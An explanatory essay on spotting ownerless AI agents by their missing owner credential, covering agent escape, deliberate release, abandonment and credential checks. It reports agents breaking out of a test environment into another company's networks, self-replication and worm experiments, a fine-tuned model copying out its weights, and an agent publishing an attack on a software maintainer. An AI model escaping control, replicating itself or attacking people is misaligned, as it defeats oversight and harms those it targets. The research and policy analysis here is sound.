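# Detecting ownerless AI agents by their missing link to a responsible owner

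## The argument for binding every AI agent to an owner

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, memory and accounts so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as comparing prices and placing an order, or writing a program and running it. Its owner is the identifiable person or organisation that answers for its actions and can stop it. Most agents presumably have an owner, but some may not. An agent might escape from the company testing it, a person might release one on purpose, or a firm might dissolve and leave its agent running. An agent is ownerless if no reachable person or organisation both answers for its actions and can stop it.

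One proposal for finding ownerless agents is to give every other agent an owner binding, a verifiable record that ties the agent or its actions to its owner. Websites, banks and sellers of computing power could then ask for the binding, and an agent without one would stand out like a car without number plates. The proposal grew out of an older aim, to find someone to hold responsible when an agent does harm. Detecting ownerless agents and assigning responsibility place different requirements on the record.

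### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers stored as files, and somebody has to pay for the computing power to run them. A model by itself only turns an input into an output, so a developer wraps it in an ordinary program, which researchers call scaffolding, to make it act. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by Cowen and Pearson, describes an agent as a "while loop", a script that calls a model. On each pass, the script sends the model a goal and some notes, and the model returns a next step. The script carries out that step through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, records the result and repeats. The stored notes are the agent's memory, and its accounts are the logins, payment cards and access keys that make the tools work.

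These parts may belong to different parties. A freelance designer's booking agent might combine a free program on a rented server, a model run by a company abroad for millions of customers, and the designer's own email address and bank card. A program can call several models, and many programs can use the same model with their own instructions and history, so the model's name is little help in identifying the owner. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights, anyone with the hardware can run the whole agent without involving an AI company.

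Whoever controls the machines that run an AI agent's weights can stop the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional that the weights never left OpenAI's own machines, so as a last resort somebody could have found those machines and cut the power. These agents were rogue, but they had an owner throughout. An agent that moved its weights from one rented server to another and paid the rent itself would be harder to stop. Ball calls such agents "self-sovereign", a term he takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song.

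### Why a website or bank often cannot tell who is behind an agent

A counterparty, meaning any service, firm or person that deals with the agent, sees almost none of this machinery. The requests a website receives can look the same whether they come from a customer's agent, a fraudster's agent or an agent with no owner.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviews the clues that services already have about who or what is using them. User accounts distinguish users, so two agents on the same login look like one customer. An access token for a service such as hotel booking usually identifies a user or device, and it does not help anyone recognise the same agent at another service. A request may include the name of an AI system, but any attacker can copy it. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, test whether a visitor is human but do not identify a bot's owner.

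Banks are better placed because know-your-customer checks oblige a seller or bank to verify a customer's identity before serving them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) accepts that at such a service an agent's actions would by default be attributable to the user. But many other services know only a pseudonym, and no comparable system exists for dealings between agents. Even a bank that knows who opened an account may not know who, or what, sent a particular payment order.

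The number of such encounters is rising fast. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in AI Frontiers, cite a July 2026 report by the internet company Cloudflare, which found that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have grown by over 1,700%. The growth rate is more informative, because the first figure also includes search crawlers and other simple bots and so overstates the share of agents.

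Agents can also start other agents, which makes it even harder to trace an action to a responsible owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household in 2030 that lets an assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The logs show a particular build of one model, which nobody claims, and several of the agents involved no longer exist. All this could happen without anyone intending harm. Tracing is harder still when someone does intend it, because the paper estimates that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

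### How the proposal developed

An early version of this argument appeared in January 2024 in *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues. The paper assessed three ways of learning where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues worried partly that a capable agent would let an untrained person do serious damage, and that enforcers would then need a way to identify the user. They called for further study and did not press for immediate adoption.

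In June 2024 *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, proposed a more definite identifier, which combines a unique string for one running instance of an AI system with a set of attributes, such as its safety certifications or past incidents. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. The identifier was meant to help when an investigator does not know whom to investigate, or when nobody knows whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues thought that attaching the user's identity might be appropriate only in high-stakes settings.

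In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025), Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, an instance of an agent, or an agent's actions. They compare it to a licence plate, since the public need not see the name behind the plate. Similarly, a service might learn only that some real person is responsible for an agent. They expect binding to make misuse easier to punish and counterparties more willing to deal with agents, because they could seek redress. They also expect it to let courts apply existing law, for example by treating the binding as evidence that an agent made a contract on someone's behalf.

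These three papers mainly aim to trace harm back to someone. In 2026 several writers turned to agents with no owner to whom harm could be traced. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib still put accountability first. They call the link from an AI's actions to a human "thin identity", and they argue in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) that every dispute over who should pay for an AI's harm presupposes knowing which AI did it. But their scheme would also hinder escaped models. Agents would act through registered companies with human owners, so an escaped copy of a model without such a company would be, in their words, "effectively unbanked", and would struggle to buy computing power from sellers who could deal with a registered customer instead.

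In July 2026, Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, addressed ownerless agents directly in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Rajagopalan sorts agents into three groups: those that one firm both builds and runs, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests five doctrines of legal liability against each group and finds that all five fail at some point in the third, because there is nobody to bear the responsibility. This third group is close to Cowen and Pearson's "untethered" agents, whose actions no one can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution.

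In Hyperdimensional, Ball explicitly argues that an identity system should make it possible to tie an agent robustly to a human user and, as a separate requirement, to pick out the individual agents that have no such tie. Hadfield and colleagues likewise mention AIs without a human principal that run on poorly monitored infrastructure to avoid detection. The proposal is still under discussion, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper from November, sets out another registration scheme that would tie each agent to an identified legal person.

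### The four premises

An incomplete register can still be useful for tracing harm. If coverage (the share of owned agents that carry a valid binding) were 50%, investigators might still trace about half of the incidents that owned agents caused. But a missing binding would be very weak evidence that an agent was ownerless, because most agents without one would belong to ordinary users who had never registered them.

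For this reason, several of the designs fit the older aim better. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* asks for the ability to link an agent to a legal entity, "but not necessarily the requirement". *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that payment services might slow down agents without an ID, but recommends still giving them access. Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme in which a counterparty may ignore identity altogether. These choices are sensible for protecting privacy and limiting friction, but they also let many agents that have owners operate without a link to them, so a missing link does not reliably identify an ownerless agent.

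This example shows the method working as intended. Suppose a web-hosting firm rents out servers by the hour, and almost all the agents that order from it have bindings. One night, it receives orders from two agents. The first works for an accountancy practice. It presents its credential, a digitally signed statement that proves its binding, and gets a server within a second. The second used to do the books for a furniture shop. When the shop closed in the spring, the issuer (the body that had checked the owner and signed the credential) cancelled the credential, but the agent kept renting servers with money the shop had left behind. The host finds no valid credential, declines the order and reports it. The issuer checks the last registration and finds that nobody has been in charge of the agent for five months.

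For the case to end that way, four things have to be true:

1. Nearly every agent with an owner carries a valid binding.
2. Counterparties can tell that they face an agent and can ask for its binding.
3. An agent with no responsible owner cannot show a valid binding.
4. Someone acts when the binding is missing.

If coverage were low, the host's report would be lost among thousands of false positives, agents that have a responsible owner but lack the documentation. The bookkeeping agent would go undetected if any of the other conditions failed.

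High coverage probably depends on law. Arbel and colleagues expect a working registry to create some demand by itself, because a firm that deals with an agent will want somebody it can sue. But they also observe that anyone who makes or uses AI agents risks liability and so has a reason to want the agents' actions to be hard to trace. They conclude that registration will eventually have to be mandatory. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal, as *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises it, would instead give legal protections to those who register an agent's function, deployer and permissions. Existing law falls far short of both approaches. The European Union's registration duty, which the same paper treats as a first step, applies only to providers of a listed class of high-risk AI systems.

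Recognising an agent is hard, partly because most proposals try to spare humans from identity checks. Under the rules that Arbel and colleagues favour, a person who shops online would face no new check, so an agent that passes for a person would face none either. Cowen and Pearson see this problem in any law that treats agents and humans differently, since each can act on the other's instructions and an agent may be able to impersonate a person. Some encounters also leave no chance to ask for a credential, as when an AI-driven vehicle knocks down a pedestrian.

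An ownerless agent may still be able to show a valid binding. Good signatures make forgery difficult, but they do less to prevent theft or to stop a willing human from supplying a binding. Cowen and Pearson raise both possibilities, noting that an agent able to pay somebody to buy hardware could surely pay somebody to open an account. They add the shell company, which has a traceable owner on paper but offers no real defendant.

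Action is perhaps the condition that the technical papers discuss least. If a seller only refuses an agent, the agent moves on to the next seller, so detection also requires someone to report it. Arbel and colleagues expect many counterparties neither to refuse nor to report. Some want anonymity for their own reasons, as a money launderer does, and others would rather not look, because checking costs money and a seller who never asked is harder to blame. Arbel and colleagues propose making a counterparty that fails to verify jointly liable for the harm.

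The expense of running models helps the method, and Ball considers it the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. An ownerless agent has to keep obtaining computing power, and each purchase gives someone a chance to ask who owns it. Cowen and Pearson accept this reasoning and would start requiring credentials when agents buy computing power. But they concede that some providers will not comply, some agents will run on privately owned hardware, and others will use stolen credentials. They expect to catch mostly agents that were already fairly law-abiding, and they defend registration more modestly, as a way to make operating outside the system harder.

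## Kinds of ownerless agent and the evidence for each

An agent has an owner if a single party is responsible for what it does, can stop it, and is within reach of the people it harms or of an authority acting for them. Usually, whoever rents the server and holds the passwords can stop the agent and is also the person a court would look to first. A party that meets only one of the first two conditions is not an owner. For example, a hosting firm can switch off any machine it rents out, but it is not normally responsible for its customers' agents. A developer might accept full liability for an escaped model but have no way to shut it down.

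At least five kinds of agent fail, for different reasons.

| Kind of agent | Who answers for it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped with its own weights | Its developer, if anyone can show which developer that is | Possibly nobody |
| Released on purpose | Nobody, if the person who released it stays anonymous | Nobody, unless that person kept a password or a share of its money |
| Abandoned | Nobody | Its host or payment provider, if either notices |
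| Owned by someone the law cannot reach | Nobody whom a court can compel | The owner |
| Started by another agent, at the end of a long chain | Somebody in principle, but nobody can work out who | Probably the same unidentified person |

Stopping an agent here means stopping every copy of it. Someone nearly always controls the machine a copy runs on, but ending that copy achieves little if others are running elsewhere. The different kinds of ownerless agent also call for different responses. Contacting the host may be enough to end an abandoned agent, but if the owner is hiding, they can restart the agent soon after it is stopped.

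### Rogue, ownerless and self-sovereign agents

An agent is rogue if it acts against its owner's wishes or without permission, so it can be rogue with or without an owner. Ball draws a similar distinction in Hyperdimensional between rogue and self-sovereign agents. The agents that reached Hugging Face in July were rogue but not self-sovereign, because they did not try to copy their weights or obtain other computing power. Conversely, Ball expects some self-sovereign agents to do useful, lawful work for pay. The furniture shop's bookkeeping agent was ownerless but not rogue, since it kept doing the job the shop had given it.

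Owner bindings address only ownership, so a rogue agent with a valid credential would pass every check. Detecting it would require examining its behaviour.

"Self-sovereign" has a more exact meaning than either word. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April paper that Dawn Song co-wrote, define such an agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and allocates the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. They require four properties:

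- **Operational independence:** the agent can use tools, run programs and deal with services without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it can obtain, manage and spend money or computing credits without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

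Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree, and they describe four levels on the way to it.

1. *Tool-assisted agents* depend on a human sponsor for accounts, computing power and money. The sponsor can end one by stopping the program or cancelling its logins.
2. *Economically self-sustained agents* hold their own funds, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet, and earn at least what they cost to run. Each still depends on one host or one account, and closing that disables the agent however rich it is.
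3. *Replication-persistent agents* treat any one machine as disposable. They rent new ones and carry over their keys, policies and memory without human help.
4. *Fully self-sovereign agents* can also rewrite their strategies and code, test the changes and put them to use, which lets them survive new rules and new countermeasures.

At Level 3, a line of agents persists if it brings new working copies online faster than other people remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

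Of the four properties, persistence corresponds to the second test, whether anyone can stop the agent, but none corresponds to the first, whether anybody answers for it. A company could in principle run a Level 4 agent, register it and accept liability for whatever it did. An abandoned agent can be ownerless even at Level 1, running on a prepaid account that nobody checks. Self-sovereign agents are the hardest ownerless agents to deal with, but they are probably not the most common.

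Ball also changes the definition by describing operational independence as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that keep a goal their developer chose, such as making money or surviving for a long time. Under their narrower definition, every self-sovereign agent has a developer, whom investigators may be able to find even after nobody can control the agent.

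In April 2026, Qu and colleagues judged that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, mainly because agents still had difficulty earning a steady income, but argued that the separate technical parts were already in use. Ball, writing after the July incident, thinks frontier systems may already have all four capabilities. Both judgements are inferred from separate abilities, since nobody has observed a complete case.

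### Escape

To escape with its own weights, an agent has to copy them off its developer's machines and find another computer that can run them. It then has to get control of that computer, by paying or breaking in, and install the software that serves the model. After that, it has to avoid being removed or move to another computer before somebody removes it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called this threat "rogue replication" in 2024. Early experiments tested parts of it. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in 2025 that an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself to another machine in 70% of trials, but they had given it access in advance. *RepliBench*, which Black and colleagues published the same year, tested more of the abilities involved, with 86 tasks in 20 families. Some of the five models tested could rent cloud machines and copy weights out past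 simple security, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to set up lasting deployments. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, created RepliBench. It scored the steps separately and never had a model perform them all in a row, and it used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could. By the institute's measure, scores rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it cautions that the improvement appears only in controlled, simplified environments.

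Three groups went further in 2026 by joining some of the steps together. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) described over 1,000 runs at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In the basic set-up, an agent ran in one isolated compartment of a server. A second compartment stood in for another computer and ran a web application with one security hole. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break in, find the login details, and install a working copy of a model and its agent program. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

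| Model | Successes | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72% of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

Air and colleagues' headline figures leave out runs in which the model refused. That seems right for judging what a malicious person could do, since they can reword the prompt or retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing. But it somewhat overstates how well an agent acting on its own would do.

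The 81% figure measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can install another company's model on a computer it has broken into, not how well it can copy itself. Claude and GPT run only on their developers' machines, so the experimenters could not give either model its own weights to copy, and both installed Qwen instead. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself. In a separate trial on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, it was given one prompt and copied itself from machine to machine three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time, without human intervention.

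Longer chains were harder, at least for the larger Qwen model, which succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. If the hops were independent and the agent had one try at each, only about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three, but a real agent could retry. At a 6% success rate, it would need about 16 tries for each new copy. Since a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, that would take about 8 to 16 hours if failures take as long as successes. By Qu and colleagues' condition, the agents would multiply only if they kept finding vulnerable machines and the owners of those machines took longer than that to remove them.

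Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they did not test this. Their prompt named the target, which had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence and stored its login details where an attacker could get at them. The target also needed enough graphics processors to run the model, and few computers facing the internet have those.

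*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) fills part of this gap. A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. Older worms relied on particular weaknesses that defenders could patch, but the worm in this study worked out a separate attack for each machine it met, using an open-weight model that ran on the machines it had taken over. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) reports 15 runs on a simulated company network of 33 machines. In a week without human involvement, the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines on average and established a lasting presence on nearly two-thirds. The network was isolated, and the researchers' own laboratory says on CleverHans that it contained the sort of vulnerabilities common in companies.

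The shortage of suitable hardware may not last either. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tried much cheaper equipment in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an October post from Anthropic. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they gave it. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 off-brand Android television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that speed, a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes.

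Zhou and Freeman then ran a full copying cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. No other open-weight model they tried completed the cycle. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and they think small self-copying models may follow soon after. They expect such models to spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

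The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the imitation devices in this experiment had an open port that required no login, and that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 spread a different model, with 8 billion parameters. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He has a point about this test, but his objection is weaker against the year's work as a whole, because Guan's worm and Palisade's agents did break into machines, and Qwen3.6-27B did replicate itself. His complaint about agency applies more widely, since Palisade's researchers also told their models to replicate.

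There is less evidence that a model would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues cite two studies. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents about it being retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In both studies, the experimenters had arranged the opportunity. The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

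In all three 2026 tests, the agents got their computing power by taking over machines, and paid for nothing. This is awkward for anyone relying on owner bindings, because an agent that breaks into a server never deals with a seller who could ask for its credential. RepliBench is older and easier, but its tasks on renting machines and passing identity checks are closer to a situation where a missing binding would be noticed. Models did badly at the identity checks in 2025, and it would be useful to know how they do now.

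For a closed frontier model, the first step, getting the weights out of a company that guards them carefully, has the least evidence. An open-weight model can skip this step. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which hosts published models, instead of copying them from the machine it was on.

### Release on purpose

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a person can create an ownerless agent deliberately rather than wait for one to escape. The open-weight models in Palisade's experiments are public, as are the programs that turned them into agents. The smaller models need only a single data-centre chip, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. It is harder to make an agent that can keep itself running afterwards.

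Some people apparently want to release ownerless agents. Ball writes that he has met people, "some of them quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe. Ball does not name them, and announcing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, but what they told him is at least direct testimony about motive. Qu and colleagues expect some releases to be open-ended experiments, like the early days of Bitcoin, and others to be businesses. They argue that a developer who fears losing a platform account has a commercial reason to build an agent that depends less on any one platform.

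The nearest real cases are cryptocurrency projects. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its developers built it to make money, and Qu and colleagues describe it as a partial form of self-sovereign agent. Spore.fun, which dates from 2024, lets agents with their own wallets reproduce, evolve and compete in a shared environment. On the four-level scale, Truth Terminal has some features of Level 2 and Spore.fun has some features of Level 3.

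Neither is close to independent. Qu and colleagues note that most such systems have a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins (cryptocurrencies whose price depends almost entirely on popularity), and that a change in one platform's policy could end them. People also designed and launched both projects. Qu and colleagues' description is less clear about how often anyone stepped in afterwards, and ownership depends on this. A developer who keeps a copy of the wallet's key, or the password to the social-media account, can still stop the agent. If the developer is also known by name, the agent has an owner, even if it posts independently.

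The money may give investigators a lead. Qu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for agents that produce offspring:

- With *independent wallets*, each new agent keeps everything it earns and the developer has neither control nor profit.
- With a *shared wallet*, all the agents pay into and draw from one fund that the developer set up. The developer profits, and can halt the agents' reproduction by withdrawing the money.
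- With *dual wallets*, each agent keeps a private balance and passes part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer, as a sort of tax.

They expect the shared and dual arrangements to appear first, because those pay the developer. If so, someone will still collect income from many early releases, and a person who takes a share of an agent's earnings is much easier to treat as its owner than one who keeps no connection to it. Fully detached agents would come from people who do not want the money, such as the performance artists Ball met.

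### Abandonment

Abandonment requires no new capability. An agent that runs on a schedule on a paid server keeps running after the person who paid for it stops monitoring it. It stops when the money runs out, a login expires or someone switches it off. Qu and colleagues write that agents that earn money could keep running indefinitely after their operators lose interest or disappear.

An agent called MJ Rathbun looked like a case of this in February 2026. Willison (2026) recounts that a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal, which was clearly the work of an AI. The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post it had written attacking him for prejudice.

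Shambaugh published his investigation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account's activity data showed it acting at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up their own agents, and nobody came forward to claim it. It posted a comment suggesting that it had deployed itself, which Shambaugh thought was confused and did not take seriously.

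Shambaugh then asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone claiming it could stay anonymous, but they had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This was in effect an improvised owner binding that covered one of the two tests, because the key would prove who controlled the agent without revealing who would answer for it.

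The operator then came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published their explanation, which described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to set up scheduled reminders for nearly everything and to manage them itself, and supervised it with replies of five to ten words. They responded to the criticism by telling it to "act more professional". The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything it was doing. They left it running for six more days after the attack appeared.

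All of this comes from an unidentified person, so some of it may be untrue. The operator also benefits from claiming not to have read the post beforehand. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive. AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md*, a catalogue entry on the case, lists the operator and the underlying model as unidentified, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also describes the operator as anonymous.

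MJ Rathbun was never abandoned, since somebody could have stopped it at any time. It failed the other test because no named person answered for it. For about a week, outsiders could not tell whether it had been abandoned or had a hidden operator. Shambaugh had the full public record of the agent's activity and help from volunteers, but the question was settled only when the operator chose to write to him. A binding check would usefully have flagged the agent in either case, but the flag alone would not have shown whether the agent had a negligent owner or none.

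A single case is not enough to tell how many agents are running unattended. Companies may well have more of them than hobbyists do, since staff leave and projects end while automated accounts stay open. Those agents would tend to do routine work on the company's own systems, where someone like Shambaugh is unlikely to notice them.

### Owners out of reach and chains too long to trace

An owner can be unreachable because of distance as well as anonymity. If a criminal group runs a fraud agent from a country that does not cooperate with the victims' police, the victims have nobody to hold responsible, even though the group controls the agent. Shell companies can produce the same result within a single country. Air and colleagues observe that criminals and state-aligned groups both have reasons to deploy self-copying agents, such as evading sanctions or keeping access to networks they have broken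 into.

Of the five kinds, this is the closest to ordinary experience, because people already hide behind software and a more capable agent only lets them do more while hidden. It is also the least ownerless, since the agent has an owner, even if that owner can't be reached. Whether the owner is reachable depends on who is asking, so the same agent could have a reachable owner in the country it operates from and none in the country where its victims live. A register kept by one government would have the same problem.

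An agent can also lose its owner through too many steps of delegation, as with the household assistant of 2030 and its seventeen copies. Qu and colleagues add that agents that revise their own strategies may drift far from their original design, so an investigator who finds the original developer may still struggle to show that the developer caused the harm.

Palisade's four-machine trial demonstrated such a chain on a small scale. By the third hop, the copy running in India had been started by a copy that another copy had started, and each had passed along the original prompt. The chain was easy to trace only because the researchers had rented all four machines and recorded the experiment. Outside an experiment, the machines would belong to three unrelated victims in different countries, any of whom might wipe the evidence while cleaning up.

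Chains of agents starting other agents will probably appear sooner than escaped agents, because they require no break-in or stolen weights. An owner binding could help a great deal if every agent had to pass its binding on to the agents it starts. If agents could start without one, the link to the owner would be lost at the first agent that failed to pass it on, and all of that agent's descendants would look ownerless even if the person at the top was behaving responsibly.

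### Hard cases

Some agents are hard to classify under the two tests. Ball imagines swarms that combine models from several companies and run on dozens of cloud providers. Each provider could switch off its own part, and together they could stop the whole swarm, but none owns it and they may not know about one another. MJ Rathbun's operator had already split the work among model providers on a small scale. It seems best to call such a swarm ownerless if no single party could find and stop all of it, because an authority could not stop it by contacting any one provider.

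A developer who shares a wallet with the agents cannot tell them what to do, but profits from them and can cut off their funds by emptying the account. Emptying it is a slow and uncertain way to stop an agent whose server is already paid for until next year. Still, most people would probably say that someone who takes the profits should answer for the damage, and treating the developer as the owner would also discourage others from setting up agents this way.

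Qu and colleagues discuss whether the law might give an agent a limited legal personality, like a company's, so that a victim could sue it and a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance. They worry that people would use such agents to avoid liability. An insured agent with nobody behind it would still be ownerless, because no person or organisation could stop it. Even so, its victims might be better off than those of an anonymous human operator.

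The most ordinary hard case is the forgotten agent. For example, a graduate student might set up an agent to watch for cheap flights, pay for a year of server time in advance, then take a job and forget about it. Eight months in, another program tricks the agent into sending spam. The student is easy to find, could switch the agent off in a minute, and would be embarrassed to learn about the spam. By the two tests, the agent has an owner as soon as someone contacts the student, but until then it behaves just like an agent whose owner has died.

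In this case, a website that received the spam could use a binding to contact the student, which is the older purpose of bindings. But the binding would not help identify the agent as ownerless, because the student registered properly and the credential is valid. It will stay valid for as long as the server runs, unless someone has to renew it periodically.

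## How a binding to an owner is made, checked and ended

An owner binding begins when an issuer checks who owns an agent, and it ends when it expires or somebody cancels it. Until then, the agent can show it to any counterparty that asks. Most of the technology is old. Arbel and colleagues point out that web browsers already run a similar check billions of times a day to confirm that they have reached the right website. Making sure that the owner is still there is newer and harder.

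### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a bakery's ordering agent has to buy a £64 thermostat for a broken oven. The baker set up the agent's binding weeks earlier by applying to an issuer, which checked her identity document and her company's registration, much as a bank would. This completed the first half of identity binding as Chan and colleagues define it. Such a check establishes only that the baker can answer for the agent. The issuer could also test whether she can stop it by asking her to pause it and then confirming that it no longer responds.

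It helps to bind an agent to an owner when the agent is new. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, an agent registered late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts.

The agent's software then generated a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. The keys are very large, mathematically related numbers. The private key produces signatures on messages, and anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from the matching private key, but not to produce one.

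The baker sent the public key to the issuer. The issuer put the key in a short file, along with a reference number for the baker, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry date, then signed the file with its own private key. The signed file is the credential. If anyone alters it, for example by changing the expiry date, the issuer's signature no longer matches.

The file doesn't have to name the owner. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the bank reveals the cardholder only if a legal process forces it to.

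When the oven breaks, the agent sends an order to a parts supplier and attaches its credential. The credential alone proves little, because every shop that has dealt with the agent has a copy. So the supplier replies with a random number it has never used before, and the agent signs that number together with the order, using its private key. An impostor who recorded an earlier purchase could not reuse the old signature, because the number would be different.

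The supplier's software then checks five things:

1. The issuer's signature is genuine, and the supplier trusts that issuer.
2. The agent's signature matches the public key in the credential.
3. The expiry date has not passed.
4. Nobody has revoked the credential.
5. A £64 purchase is within the agent's limits.

Arbel and colleagues expect a check against a public registry to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The supplier can do most of the check alone, but it needs up-to-date information from the issuer to know whether a credential has been revoked. It could ask the issuer about every order, but the issuer would then learn where the baker shops, and the check would fail whenever the issuer's server was down. Or it could download a list of revoked credentials every few hours, but then a credential revoked at nine might still work at noon.

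The supplier accepts the order but does not offer delivery, so the agent starts a sub-agent to book a courier. The sub-agent generates its own key pair, and the agent signs a narrower credential for it, valid for one courier booking of up to £15 before 6 p.m. that day. The courier firm receives both credentials. It checks that the issuer signed the first, that the agent signed the second, and that the second stays within the limits of the first. If the baker cancels the agent's credential, the sub-agent's stops working too. The courier's records still lead back to the baker, even though the sub-agent may exist for less than a minute.

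Delegation is the least developed of these steps. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung surveyed standards and regulation in *AI Identity* (April 2026). They judged that OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, handles one step of delegation well but cannot chain several. The household assistant with its seventeen copies would need several steps chained together.

### What a check can return

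| Result | What the counterparty finds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | The customer presents no credential | The customer may be a person, an agent whose owner never registered it, or an ownerless agent |
| Invalid | A signature fails, or the counterparty does not trust the issuer | Forgery, a copied credential without its private key, a software fault, or an unfamiliar issuer |
| Expired | The credential is genuine but out of date | Nobody renewed it, because the owner forgot, no longer wanted the agent, or has gone |
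| Revoked | The credential is genuine and in date, but cancelled | The owner or issuer withdrew it, perhaps because the company closed or someone stole the key |
| Valid | Every check passes | The issuer had verified an owner by the last renewal, and whoever is presenting the credential can use the private key |

An expired or revoked credential is more useful to an investigator than no credential, because the issuer can look up the last known owner and try to reach them. A valid credential does not prove that an agent still has a responsible owner, because the situation may have changed since the last renewal, and a stolen key would also pass the check.

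An order above the agent's limit fails even if the binding is sound, just as a valid card is declined for a payment over its limit. If the issuer is unreachable, the check may not finish, and the counterparty has to decide whether to go ahead. A shop selling thermostats could reasonably take that risk, but a company renting out powerful servers probably shouldn't.

### What the issuer can bind

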